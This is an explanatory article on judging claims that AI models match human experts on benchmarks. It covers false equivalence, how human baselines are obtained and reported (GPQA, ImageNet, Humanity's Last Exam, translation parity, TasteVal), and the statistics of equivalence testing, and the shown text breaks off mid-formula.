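# Claims that AI systems match human experts on benchmarks, tested for false equivalence

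## What a claim of expert parity says and how to test it

A parity claim is a claim that an AI system performs as well as human experts, based on a comparison of scores. Developers make such claims when they release a model, and newspapers shorten them to say that the model "matches doctors" or works "at expert level". Even if the scores are sound, the step from similar scores to a conclusion about the system and the experts needs checking. The usual mistake here is false equivalence, treating two things as equal because they share a feature, although they differ in degree or in other ways that matter to the conclusion.

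### Two launches, a year apart

OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a statement from Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Test-takers must work out how unfamiliar interactive environments operate. Kamradt reported that Astra used actions more efficiently than the foundation's human baseline on 96% of the levels, and concluded that the model had effectively reached human level on the benchmark.

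That claim is careful because it covers one test and compares the model with people in general, not with specialists. The talk around the launch went much further. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), though he left users to decide whether Astra fits the definition. PBS had explained a year earlier that AGI is supposed to surpass humans at economically valuable work. Completing levels in a puzzle environment is a small part of that, but a reader who sees both statements on the same day can easily take the test result as proof of Brockman's belief.

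OpenAI had used stronger language on less evidence in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. In a briefing before the launch, chief executive Sam Altman compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student. He said GPT-5 was the first model that "really feels like talking to an expert in any topic", and specified a PhD-level expert (BBC, *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*). At the launch event, he compared using the model to talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything", PBS reported. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) offered "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands".

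None of these phrases contains a human score. "Feels like" describes an impression, and "state-of-the-art performance," on the same OpenAI page, compares GPT-5 with other AI systems rather than with people. A PhD certifies original research in one narrow subject, so no living person fits the description of a PhD-level expert in anything. Later OpenAI claims included a measurement. DQI's *OpenAI launches GPT 5.2 with advanced research capabilities* relayed the company's statement that GPT-5.2 matched or surpassed human experts on most "well-specified" tasks in GDPval, a benchmark of professional work.

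### Benchmarks, scores and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks together with a rule for marking the answers. A score is a number that summarizes the marks, most often the share of tasks the test taker got right. If a test has n tasks, and each mark x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

A score of 80% on a hundred questions can come from about 5 × 10²⁰ different patterns of right and wrong answers, which is the number of ways to choose the twenty wrong ones. If two test takers both score 80%, the score alone therefore does not show that they are alike in any other way.

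Even the total depends on what the scorer counts. For ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI gives Astra a score of 99%, while Kamradt's 96% is the share of levels on which the model beat the human baseline. According to a footnote, OpenAI ran Astra through its own harness, the software that connects a model to a test, and changed two settings to bring the result closer to real-world use. The score might have been different with another harness.

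The human baseline is the score that a stated group of people got on the test under stated conditions. Both the group and the conditions matter, as Microsoft's work on medical diagnosis shows. In its MAI-DxO system, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, question a simulated patient, order tests and debate until they reach a diagnosis. In the 2025 version of the experiment, the system solved 85% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and 21 American and British doctors solved 19.9%. The doctors were all generalists, and according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, they worked without search engines, textbooks, colleagues, specialists or AI.

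Microsoft published further results in the journal *Science* in October 2026, this time with two figures for doctors. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gave accuracies of 83% for the system, 22% for doctors without reference materials, and 36% for doctors with textbooks and internet search. The system was therefore nearly four times as accurate as doctors who couldn't look things up, and a little over twice as accurate as those who could. The Korean article led with the larger ratio, while Reuters reported "more than twice as accurate as general physicians" in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Both ratios are correct, but a reader who sees only one can't infer the other.

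### Three readings of "matches experts"

Somebody who says that a model matches experts may mean any of these:

- Equal score: on this test, under these conditions, the system and the experts got about the same number.
- Equal ability: across the whole field that the test samples, the system can do what the experts can do.
- Fit to replace: an employer, client or patient could use the system in the expert's place and lose nothing that matters.

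Kamradt's statement is of the equal-score kind, with ordinary people in the experts' seat. Altman's was about equal ability, in every field at once. Written out in full, the argument that leads from scores to replacement runs like this:

- Premise: on benchmark B, the system scored s.
- Premise: on benchmark B, a group of experts scored about s.
- Conclusion (equal score): the system and the experts do about equally well on B.
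- Further conclusion (equal ability): the system is as able as the experts in the field.
- Further conclusion (fit to replace): the system can take the experts' place.

If the testers measured the AI system and the experts properly, the equal-score conclusion follows from the premises, since it nearly restates them. The further conclusions are all about the field or the job, which neither premise mentions, so the premises don't support them.

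Equal ability follows only if we add the premise that whoever scores s on B also has the other abilities of the experts who score s on B. Examiners have reasons to believe something like this about people. A candidate who passes a medical licensing exam has also spent years on hospital wards, and the exam samples a set of skills that the training produced together. A model learned to produce its answers differently, so the fact that these skills occur together in people is no evidence about what else the model can do, which has to be tested separately.

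To conclude that a system is fit to replace experts, the argument must also show that the tasks in B, the mix of easy and hard cases, and the consequences of a mistake all resemble those of the actual job. These premises need evidence beyond the score, and where that evidence exists, the argument may be a good one.

Equal ability and replacement are separate readings of a parity claim, and evidence for one does not establish the other. Pocket calculators replaced human clerks at the narrow task of arithmetic without coming anywhere near equal ability in mathematics. A system with a structural engineer's full ability would still be unable to replace the engineer where the law requires a licensed person to sign the drawings.

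Microsoft's diagnostic results show how far apart the readings can lie. The company's announcement bears the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). What the experiment established was a large lead in score over generalists. As EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) pointed out, the simulation did not establish patient outcomes, and Microsoft still had a hospital study ahead of it. (This is a claim to beat doctors, not to equal them, but "better than" rests on the same comparison of scores and needs the same extra premises.)

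### What makes an equivalence false

Logically Fallacious' *False Equivalence* describes the fallacy as concluding that two things are equal because they share a characteristic. Nobody would accept the argument in that form, since any two things share some characteristic. It persuades people when the shared characteristic is real and sounds important.

A standard example of false equivalence is the argument that the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico was no more harmful than a neighbor dripping oil on the ground while changing the oil in a car. Both events can be called spills because both put oil where it does not belong, but the argument ignores the difference in scale. The neighbor spilled perhaps a pint, while Deepwater Horizon spilled 210 million US gallons, or about 1.7 billion pints. That is a difference of nine orders of magnitude, or nine factors of ten.

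The example shows both parts of the mistake, a shared trait and a neglected difference in degree. The website Logically Fallacious also includes oversimplification and the neglect of other important factors, which need not be differences in degree. In one of the site's examples, a military strike and a murder may both kill civilians but differ in intent and level of responsibility.

In a looser version of the fallacy, the trait that the two sides appear to share is only similar. This happens easily with test scores. If a model scores 80% with the full case file and a doctor scores 80% with only a summary, the scores are equal but measure performance on different tasks.

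### Four questions for a parity claim

Jarrette and Daly, in their textbook chapter in *False Equivalences*, check a comparison by asking whether the similarities are relevant and meaningful. A similarity is relevant if it bears on the topic. A Twinkie (an American snack cake) and a banana are both yellow, but that is irrelevant to a comparison of their nutritional value. A similarity is meaningful if the two things share the trait to a similar degree. Both foods provide nutrition, but in very different amounts.

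Add the definition of the fallacy to this check, and four questions come out:

1. What exactly is shared?
2. Is it relevant to the conclusion?
3. Is it shared to a similar degree?
4. Which omitted differences would change the conclusion?

The question about what is shared comes from the definition, in which the supposedly shared trait may be only a similar one. The questions about relevance and degree come from Jarrette and Daly's two conditions. The question about omitted differences comes from the neglected factors in Logically Fallacious' description, and a careful person would ask it of any argument from analogy, to check whether the two cases differ in a way that breaks the inference. The list is a working tool drawn from these sources and has no official standing. Logically Fallacious reports finding no academic reference for false equivalence and describes it as a fallacy of degree,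 in which people can reasonably disagree about how big a difference is too big.

In their textbook, Jarrette and Daly ask whether a similarity relates to the topic. We deliberately ask whether it relates to the conclusion, which is stricter. Almost any benchmark score relates to the topic of AI, but the same score can support one conclusion and be useless for another.

The 2026 Microsoft result does not by itself show that the system diagnoses better than doctors do. The system and the doctors had the same 304 cases and the same task, naming the diagnosis, which is a large part of what anyone wants from a diagnostician. The system also did much better, scoring 83% against the doctors' 36%, and 80% against 47% on a separate set of emergency cases. But the conclusion omits a difference that 박 noted, citing the technology site TechCrunch: specialists or teams of doctors normally handle cases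 this hard, while the doctors in the study were internists and general practitioners.

That difference doesn't affect the conclusion that the system beats generalists with a search engine on difficult published cases. But the study can't show that the system beats the doctors who would actually treat these patients, because it has no data on them.

### Sound analogies and true conclusions

Plenty of good reasoning uses analogy, which also begins with a shared feature. We observe that two things are alike in certain respects and infer that they are probably alike in one more, without calling them equal. If a hospital compares a model with its own radiologists on several thousand of last year's scans and finds that both miss about the same share of fractures, the manager may expect them to do about equally well next month on scans from the same machines and the same kind of patients. That inference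 is sound because the similarity bears directly on the prediction, and nobody has identified a difference between last year's scans and next month's that would undermine it. The same evidence doesn't support the conclusion that the hospital no longer needs radiologists, because they also advise surgeons on which scan to order, and the hospital didn't compare the model with them on that work.

Logically Fallacious warns that listeners sometimes hear an equivalence where the speaker meant only an analogy. Altman's comparison of successive models to high school, college and PhD levels probably deserves some leeway for this reason. It is harmless enough as a way of saying that each model gave better answers than the one before, but the word "legitimate" makes that reading harder to defend.

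A bad argument can have a true conclusion. Suppose someone argues that whales are mammals because they breathe air, as dogs do. Whales are mammals, but the reasoning is worthless because crocodiles breathe air too. Similarly, exposing a false equivalence removes a reason to believe the parity claim without showing that the claim is false. The absence of specialists from Microsoft's comparison is no evidence that specialists would have won, and the question stays open until somebody tests them. A critic who says "the model is different, so it cannot be as good" makes a similar mistake, by assuming that a difference matters without showing that it would change the conclusion.

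### Differences that equal scores can hide

Five kinds of difference are worth asking about with AI benchmarks. One is the severity of errors, which corresponds directly to the oil example. A test that marks every answer either right or wrong would count a spill of a pint and a spill of 210 million gallons as one error each.

| Difference | What two equal scores leave open | Question that brings it out |
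|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Whether both sides took the same test under comparable conditions, and how close two scores must be to count as equal | What exactly is shared? |
| Causes of errors | Whether the system and the experts succeed for the same reasons, so that success on the test carries over to new cases | Is it relevant to the conclusion? |
| Size of errors | Whether a typical wrong answer would do slight or serious harm if somebody acted on it | Is it shared to a similar degree? |
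| Base rates (how common each kind of case is where people use the system) | Whether the test's mix of cases resembles the mix in practice | Which omitted differences would change the conclusion? |
| Task scope (the part of a job that the test covers) | Whether the system can also do the work that the test left out or that the testers did in advance | Which omitted differences would change the conclusion? |

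## How the human score is obtained

A parity claim compares two scores, and the human one usually gets less attention. It tends to appear as a single figure in a table or a dotted line across a chart, but it depends on who took the test, how long they had, what they could look up, and how their results were combined. Any of these choices can move the human score by more than the gap between the system and the experts.

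### Who takes the test, and under what conditions

The word "expert" can cover people with different levels of training. *SciPredict* (2026) is a benchmark on which people and models predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. Of its human test takers, 74.4% had a doctorate, 17.9% a master's degree and 7.7% a bachelor's degree. *SciPredict* matched each person to tasks in their own subfield, which probably matters more than the degree, since someone with a doctorate in biochemistry is close to a layperson in particle physics. Each person answered the questions twice, the second time with background notes, because the models also had two rounds.

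GPQA shows how much the human score depends on whether people answer questions in their own field. David Rein and colleagues published this set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry in 2023. They hired people who had or were pursuing a doctorate to write the questions, and other specialists in the same field to answer them. The specialists got 65% right, or 74% not counting errors they recognized in hindsight as clear mistakes. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with full access to the web and typically more than half an hour per question. Random guessing would give 25%. A model that scored 50% would have beaten the highly educated people from other fields but not the specialists.

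Even with the right specialists, two teams can get different numbers. The best-known part of GPQA is Diamond, a set of 198 questions that Rein's team selected because the specialists tended to get them right and most of the outsiders got them wrong. The original specialists scored about 81% on Diamond, but that figure is too high because their correct answers helped decide which questions were included. For the launch of its o1 model in September 2024, OpenAI recruited a new group of experts with PhDs, who scored about 70%. The model scored about 77%, and OpenAI announced that it had surpassed human experts on the benchmark, though its score was below the original specialists' 81%. OpenAI's human score is the better one because its experts had no part in choosing the questions, but a reader who saw only one of the two scores would not know there was another.

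Time and tools also matter, as they did for the doctors in Microsoft's study. Sometimes the conditions depend on who collected the data. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) takes its human baseline from an online course on shipping dangerous goods by sea. The raw average was 88.4%, but candidates took the test right after seeing the course material and could repeat it as often as they liked. The platform also did not record scores below the pass mark of 75%, so the average could not have fallen below 75%, however badly people did.

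The researchers put the human score at 87.7% on one section of the questions after a statistical correction, but conceded that they couldn't adjust for how fresh the material was in the candidates' minds. They also noted that a practitioner would look up the rule in the code instead of working from memory. The people and the models both had to answer from memory, so the comparison between them is reasonably fair, but it doesn't measure how well either would do the work.

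The answer key affects the human score too. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, paid 117 people $15 an hour to answer a sample of 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, mostly on social and moral judgment. The participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. When asked to tell supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The official label for the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was "unsupportive", but participants rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average. A model that had learned to reproduce such labels would look superhuman. Answer keys in physics or law are presumably more reliable, but a low expert score is still a reason to check the key before concluding that the experts are poor.

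### The average, the best person and the best attempt

Once the testers have settled all of this and have honest results, they still have to decide what to report. In this invented example, three experts and one model each do four tasks, which graders mark from 0 to 100.

| | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 90 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Expert 2 | 50 | 90 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
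| Expert 3 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Best attempt on each task | 90 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 85 |
| Model | 75 | 65 | 80 | 60 | 70 |

The same sixteen marks support three different claims. The average over all the experts is 60, so a developer could announce that the model outperforms human experts by ten points. The best expert scored 70, so the developer could equally say that the model matches human experts. Compared with the best attempt on each task, the model is 15 points behind.

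The average expert score is the right baseline for someone who would otherwise hire an expert more or less at random, and the best expert's score is right for someone who knows who that expert is and can hire them. Taking the best attempt on each task gives the score of a composite expert who doesn't exist. An organization could get that score only by having every expert do every task and then knowing which attempt to keep.

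The composite also improves with the number of people, even if none of them gets any better. If each expert has a probability p of solving a task, and their successes are independent, then the chance that at least one of k experts solves it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one expert solves 60% of tasks (p = 0.6), taking the best of three experts' answers on each task raises the score to 94%, and the best of five raises it to 99%. Real experts tend to fail the same tasks, so the true rise is smaller. The same calculation applies to a model that gets several tries, so comparing the best of three people with a single model run favours the people, and comparing one person with the best of three model runs favours the model.

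The most famous human baseline in AI depended on whose score was reported. ImageNet was an image recognition contest with 1,000 categories, in which an answer counted as an error if none of five guesses was right. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2015) reported a human error rate of 5.1%. That was the score of one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who practiced on 500 images and then labeled 1,500. A second annotator, who practiced on only 100 images, labeled 258 and got 12.0% of them wrong. GoogLeNet, the best system of 2014, had an error rate of 6.7%, which was higher than Karpathy's but well below the second annotator's and also below the two annotators' unweighted average of about 8.6%.

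The human error rate that continued to be cited was Karpathy's 5.1%. In February 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94% in a paper with "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in its title. "Human-level" referred to Karpathy's score. Sampling error could easily account for the 0.16-point gap, and the comparison was with only one person, a diligent graduate student who had to learn to tell apart well over a hundred dog breeds for the task. Kaiming He and colleagues did warn that the result did not mean machine vision had overtaken human vision in general.

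In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) had an OpenAI coding model write 20 data analysis scripts for a statistics competition that nine teams of PhD-level statisticians had entered in 2016. By average size of error, eight of the scripts did about as well as the middling human entries, and none did as well as the best. So the model reached expert level in either 40% of its attempts or none, depending on which statisticians count as experts.

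### When other people grade the experts

A translation has no single right answer, so the human score in a translation test is a rating, and researchers must also choose the raters. In March 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. Bilingual crowd workers scored the translations one sentence at a time on how well each conveyed the meaning of the source. Hassan's team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for the machine and those for the human translators, and their results met that definition.

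Within months, two groups retested the result using translations that Microsoft had released. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, replaced the crowd workers with professional translators, who saw a human and a machine version side by side and picked the better one. Half of the experiment used single sentences and the other half whole articles. On single sentences, the professionals preferred the machine's rendering of the meaning 50% of the time and the human's 41%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On whole articles, they preferred the machine's 37% of the time and the human's 52%. They also favored the human translations for how well they read as English, on both sentences and articles.

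The human score can depend on how much text raters see at once. A translator has to keep names and terms consistent and make it clear who "she" is three sentences later. A rater who sees one sentence at a time can't notice mistakes of this kind, so human translators get no credit for avoiding them in a test built from isolated sentences.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Antonio Toral and colleagues also showed raters the sentences in context, and compared professional translators with non-experts as raters. The professionals saw a wider gap between human and machine translations, and agreed with each other more. Toral's group also found that about half of the test set's "Chinese" source text was English news translated into Chinese, and such text tends to be simpler. The machine and human translations were rated about the same on that half, but the human ones were rated clearly better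 on articles originally written in Chinese.

None of this showed that Microsoft had misreported its results. With those raters, those sentences and that definition, there was no significant difference. The dispute also has no bearing on how well current models translate, because the systems of 2018 are long obsolete. It did show that a finding of "no difference" can be due to the raters, since raters who can't tell good work from very good work will usually score the two the same.

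### The 90% on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, including Biblical Hebrew and hummingbird anatomy. Human experts supposedly score about 90% on it. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reported that they "score around 90% in their respective domains", and that the best model scored 48.4% in February 2026. Perrett's team also wrote that human experts answered 90% of the questions correctly, and cited the *Nature* version of the HLE paper.

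*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) gives accuracies for eight models, from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 25.3% for GPT-5, but no score for people. It mentions a gap between the models and "the expert human frontier" but doesn't quantify it. The original version, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), has no expert score either. Students worked through a sample of the questions as an audit, but Phan's team reported no accuracy for them. The team's published expert disagreement rate of 15.4% measures how often reviewers disputed the official answers, not how well experts did on the exam.

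The 90% is therefore not a measurement from the benchmark's own papers. Measuring it would require specialists in over a hundred subjects, since no one is an expert in all of them, each answering only questions written by others. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had people answer HLE questions under test conditions, but they were novices.

The figure probably sounded plausible because nearly a thousand academics and other specialists wrote the questions, each with a worked solution, and reviewers with graduate degrees checked them. That doesn't mean an expert could answer nearly all of them, because a person who writes a question about their own research knows the answer, but a colleague in the same department may not. "Expert-level" describes the knowledge that the questions call for, not how many of them a typical expert would get right.

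The organizers' choice of questions makes an imaginary human score even more misleading. They tried each candidate question on several leading models and discarded it if the models could answer it. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed this filter and went to human reviewers. The organizers acknowledge that the filter is partly responsible for the models' low scores. Nobody removed the questions that human experts found easy, so even a properly measured human score would have come from a test biased against the models of 2024. Newer models score much higher, and as they approach 90%, someone will almost certainly claim that AI has matched human experts on HLE, even though no expert score has been measured.

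### A recent baseline built with care

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark published in October, is an example of how to do better. It tests whether a model can design good machine learning experiments and learn from the results. People and models describe their experiments in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one for both, carries them out, so programming skill doesn't affect the score. Each attempt at one of the eight tasks gets 40 hours on one H100, a chip used for training AI, and at most 120 hours of elapsed time.

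Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers who had experience directly related to the tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field and writing a short literature review. They weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

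The human baseline is the best expert's score, while a model's score is an average over six runs per task, so the comparison favors the humans. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 still averaged 1.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.31, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1. Jaffe and Sherburn also estimate that the best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the model to reach the same quality, though the interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The model's lead would have been larger if they had used the average expert as their baseline, as many developers do.

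The human score still has a minor weakness in that it comes from the best of two or three people, who may not include the best person in the field. The experts also seem to have had some trouble with the setup. An automatic monitor rejected an average of 5.6 of the roughly 49 experiments they proposed per attempt, mostly for being too vague, compared with about 0.5 of Opus 5.5's 24. Rejections used up no chip time and became much rarer as people got used to the system, so Jaffe and Sherburn don't regard them as clear evidence that the experts were held back.

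Both sides had equal computing time, but a human attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary at $119 an hour, while Opus 5.5 cost $282. A fair comparison gives both sides the same amount of whichever is scarce, chip hours or money. A lab that is short of chips will care about chip hours.

One of their side experiments shows how easily a good human baseline can stop being a fair comparison. On four of the tasks, they hid the scoring method from the slightly older Opus 5.0 to imitate research without a given measure of progress. Its computing advantage over the experts fell from 1.12 under normal conditions to 0.54. But the experts had been able to see their scores, so Jaffe and Sherburn treat 0.54 as a lower bound on how the model would compare with experts who couldn't. To find the actual figure, they would have to pay people to do the tasks again.

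### What developers disclose

Readers can only make such objections if the testers publish the details. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Where a developer uses a human baseline, STREAM asks for three things:

- who the people were and how the developer recruited them
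- their results, and any differences between their test and the AI's
- how the developer got them to perform, which would cover matters such as time, tools and incentives

A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical, and offer some other point of comparison. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for fully describing a very poor baseline, though the description would at least make its flaws obvious.

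Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate STREAM, and the researchers chose them because they were among the most detailed available. Of 23 criteria, at least one report satisfied 16 in part and eight in full. The reports met fewer criteria for any single test. Even counting those met only in part, the highest totals were 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

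Google DeepMind's safety report compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models, leaving out an important comparison with human experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

Their repair also had a flaw, which they point out. On one of the six, the Virology Capabilities Test, the experts had taken a version that required them to find every correct option, while Gemini took an easier one that required picking only one. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the easier version, but 44% and 35%, respectively, on the harder one. So the virology comparison favors Gemini by an unknown amount, perhaps fifteen points or more if Gemini resembles the OpenAI models.

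### What a cheap baseline can support

Good human baselines are expensive, which is a fair objection to requiring them. At TasteVal's average cost per attempt, 24 expert attempts would come to about $219,000 for a benchmark with eight tasks, and models improve so fast that the comparison may be out of date within a year. If developers had to meet that standard every time, most would publish no human score, and readers would see a percentage they couldn't interpret.

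A flawed human baseline can still be useful if we know whether it is too high or too low. If it is too low because the testers rushed people, took away their reference books or recruited from the wrong field, a model that scores below it is clearly not at expert level on the test, but beating it is weak evidence of expertise. If it is too high, perhaps because the testers kept only the best attempts or passing grades, beating it is impressive, but falling short leaves the question open. TasteVal's result is persuasive because choosing the best attempt on its tasks put the model at a disadvantage.

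Small samples can still be useful. Karpathy's 5.1% error rate on ImageNet shows that a person with some practice can do that well, so any system with a much higher error rate had not reached the human limit. It doesn't measure how well people in general recognize the images.

Whether it is worse to set the human score too low or too high depends on what the comparison is for. In advertising, the danger is a score that is too low, because it makes the product look better than it is. A score that is too high is the danger in a safety assessment, because performance below expert level can serve as a threshold for ruling out a risk, as Reed and colleagues note. A developer who relied on an inflated expert score would rule out the risk too soon.

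## When two accuracy scores count as equal

Even when testers have measured the human score well and it matches the model's, both scores come from a limited set of questions, and on another set either could have been several points higher or lower. Testers commonly deal with this by running a significance test and calling the two sides equal if it finds no significant difference, as Hassan's team did with translation. But a benchmark with few questions will seldom show a significant difference even if there is a large one, so by that standard, using fewer questions makes a finding of parity more likely.

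### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

In a significance test, we assume that the two sides are equally good and calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. If that is less than 5% of the time, the gap counts as statistically significant. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no difference worth caring about, or that there is one and the data are too few or too variable to reveal it.

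Take a model and a group of experts who each get 70% on 198 questions, the number in GPQA Diamond. The standard error of a score is the typical size of its chance error. For an accuracy p on n questions, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

which here is about 3.3 points. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference between them is

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²) ≈ 4.6 points

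A gap is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 points. If the experts' true accuracy were 72.5% and the model's 67.5%, a test of this size would miss the gap about four times in five. If the true accuracies were 75% and 65%, it would miss the gap about four times in ten.

OpenAI's o1 beat the company's own panel of experts on Diamond by about seven points. The gap is not significant on this calculation, though it might have been in a question-by-question comparison. Nobody would conclude from this that o1 and the experts were equal, and the same caution should apply when the gap is zero.

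Small tests can also show differences that aren't real. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight models questions from the American law school admission test, using three prompts. On an official test of 77 questions, one small model scored 53% with one prompt and 70% with another, a significant difference. On 1,037 questions from other tests, the same model's three scores were within two points of each other.

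### The equivalence margin and the two one-sided tests

A test can show that the difference between two scores is too small to matter, but not that it is exactly zero. Before the test, the testers have to set the equivalence margin, Δ, which is the largest difference that would not matter in practice.

The usual procedure is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. It has a long history in drug regulation, and Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, wrote a standard introduction to it for psychologists. For a model and a group of experts, it goes like this:

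1. Choose Δ, say 5 points.
2. Give the test, and calculate the difference d (the model's score minus the experts') and its standard error.
3. Assume that the model is worse by Δ or more. Reject this if (d + Δ) / SE is above 1.645.
4. Assume that the model is better by Δ or more. Reject this if (d − Δ) / SE is below −1.645.
5. If the data reject both assumptions, the scores are equivalent within Δ.

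A result would pass 1.645 in the given direction by chance alone only 5% of the time. A shortcut that always gives the same result is to check whether the whole 90% confidence interval, d ± 1.645 × SE, lies between −Δ and +Δ.

In the example the two scores are identical, so d is 0, and 5 / 4.6 is about 1.1, well short of 1.645. The 90% interval runs from −7.6 to +7.6 points, so the data don't show that the model and the experts are equal within 5 points. With scores around 70%, no result on 198 questions could have shown it, because the interval would be too wide to fit between −5 and +5.

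If the true difference is zero and the testers want an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence, the number of questions they need on each side is

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / Δ²

where 1.282 leaves each of the two tests a 10% chance of failing. With p = 0.7 and Δ = 0.05, that comes to about 1,440 questions, more than seven times as many as Diamond has. If the model is really 2 points worse, which is still inside the margin, the number rises to about 2,900.

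A buyer often doesn't mind if the model is better than the experts. In that case the testers can skip step 4 and show only that the model is not worse by more than Δ, which statisticians call non-inferiority. Showing this takes about 1,040 questions here, because only one test has to succeed (0.842 replaces 1.282 in the formula). Most advertisers who say a model "matches experts" need to support only this weaker claim.

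### Choosing the margin

Drug regulators conventionally count a generic drug as equivalent to the original if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between them, on a measure such as the amount absorbed, lies between 0.80 and 1.25. AI has no such convention, and the choice of margin can change whether a model counts as equivalent to people. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared eight models with human respondents on support for affordable housing near their homes. One model was equivalent to the respondents under the margin fixed in advance, 0.20 points on the support scale. None would have been equivalent with a margin of 0.10, and two would have been with 0.25.

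The choice of margin can be less arbitrary if it is based on how much people differ from each other. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) does this for labeling tasks by replacing one human annotator with a model and checking whether agreement in the group changes by less than a set fraction of the normal human variation. This makes sense where the labels are matters of judgment, but less so where experts disagree because some of them are bad at the job, since worse experts make the margin wider. For a test with right answers, it is probably better to base the margin on the consequences of extra mistakes. A 5-point margin means accepting up to five more mistakes in every hundred cases.

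A developer who picks the margin after seeing the results can always find one wide enough to make two scores count as equal. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) is an example of more honest practice, though it compares models with each other. The researchers fixed a margin of 5 points and found one of their setups equivalent to GPT-5.2. They could show equivalence to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 only within 7 points, so they reported "near-parity there, not a match".

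Ku also used TOST, with a margin of 2 points. Changing the prompt made no significant difference to any of the eight models' scores on the 1,037 questions. Ku could show that the scores were equivalent for GPT-5, but couldn't show it in any comparison for the two small models. Reporting only the significance tests would have hidden this difference between the models.

### Questions, runs and people

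The figure of 1,440 assumes that the two scores are independent. If the model and the experts answer the same questions, the testers can compare them question by question, and much of the variation cancels out because some questions are hard for everybody. With r as the correlation between the two sides' marks,

SE(paired) = SE(independent) × √(1 − r)

and the number of questions needed shrinks by the factor 1 − r. A correlation of 0.5 would cut 1,440 to 720. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually about as large as that of a single model's score, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Those were pairs of language models, trained on similar data by similar methods. A model and a human expert are probably less alike, so pairing them should save less. It also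 requires the experts' marks on every question, and developers often publish only their average.

A benchmark score is less certain when the questions are related. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 math problems from a benchmark that makes many variants of each problem template. When every problem in a set came from a different template, the standard deviation of a model's score across sets was 2.7 points. With 10 templates and 10 variants of each, it was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% interval contained the true score only about half the time. Anyone who calculates a margin of error from the number of questions should therefore check how many of them are independent.

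The choice of questions is one source of chance in a model's score. Another is that the model may answer the same question differently if asked again. When testers run every question K times and average the results, the variance of the score is

(variance between questions + variance between runs / K) / n

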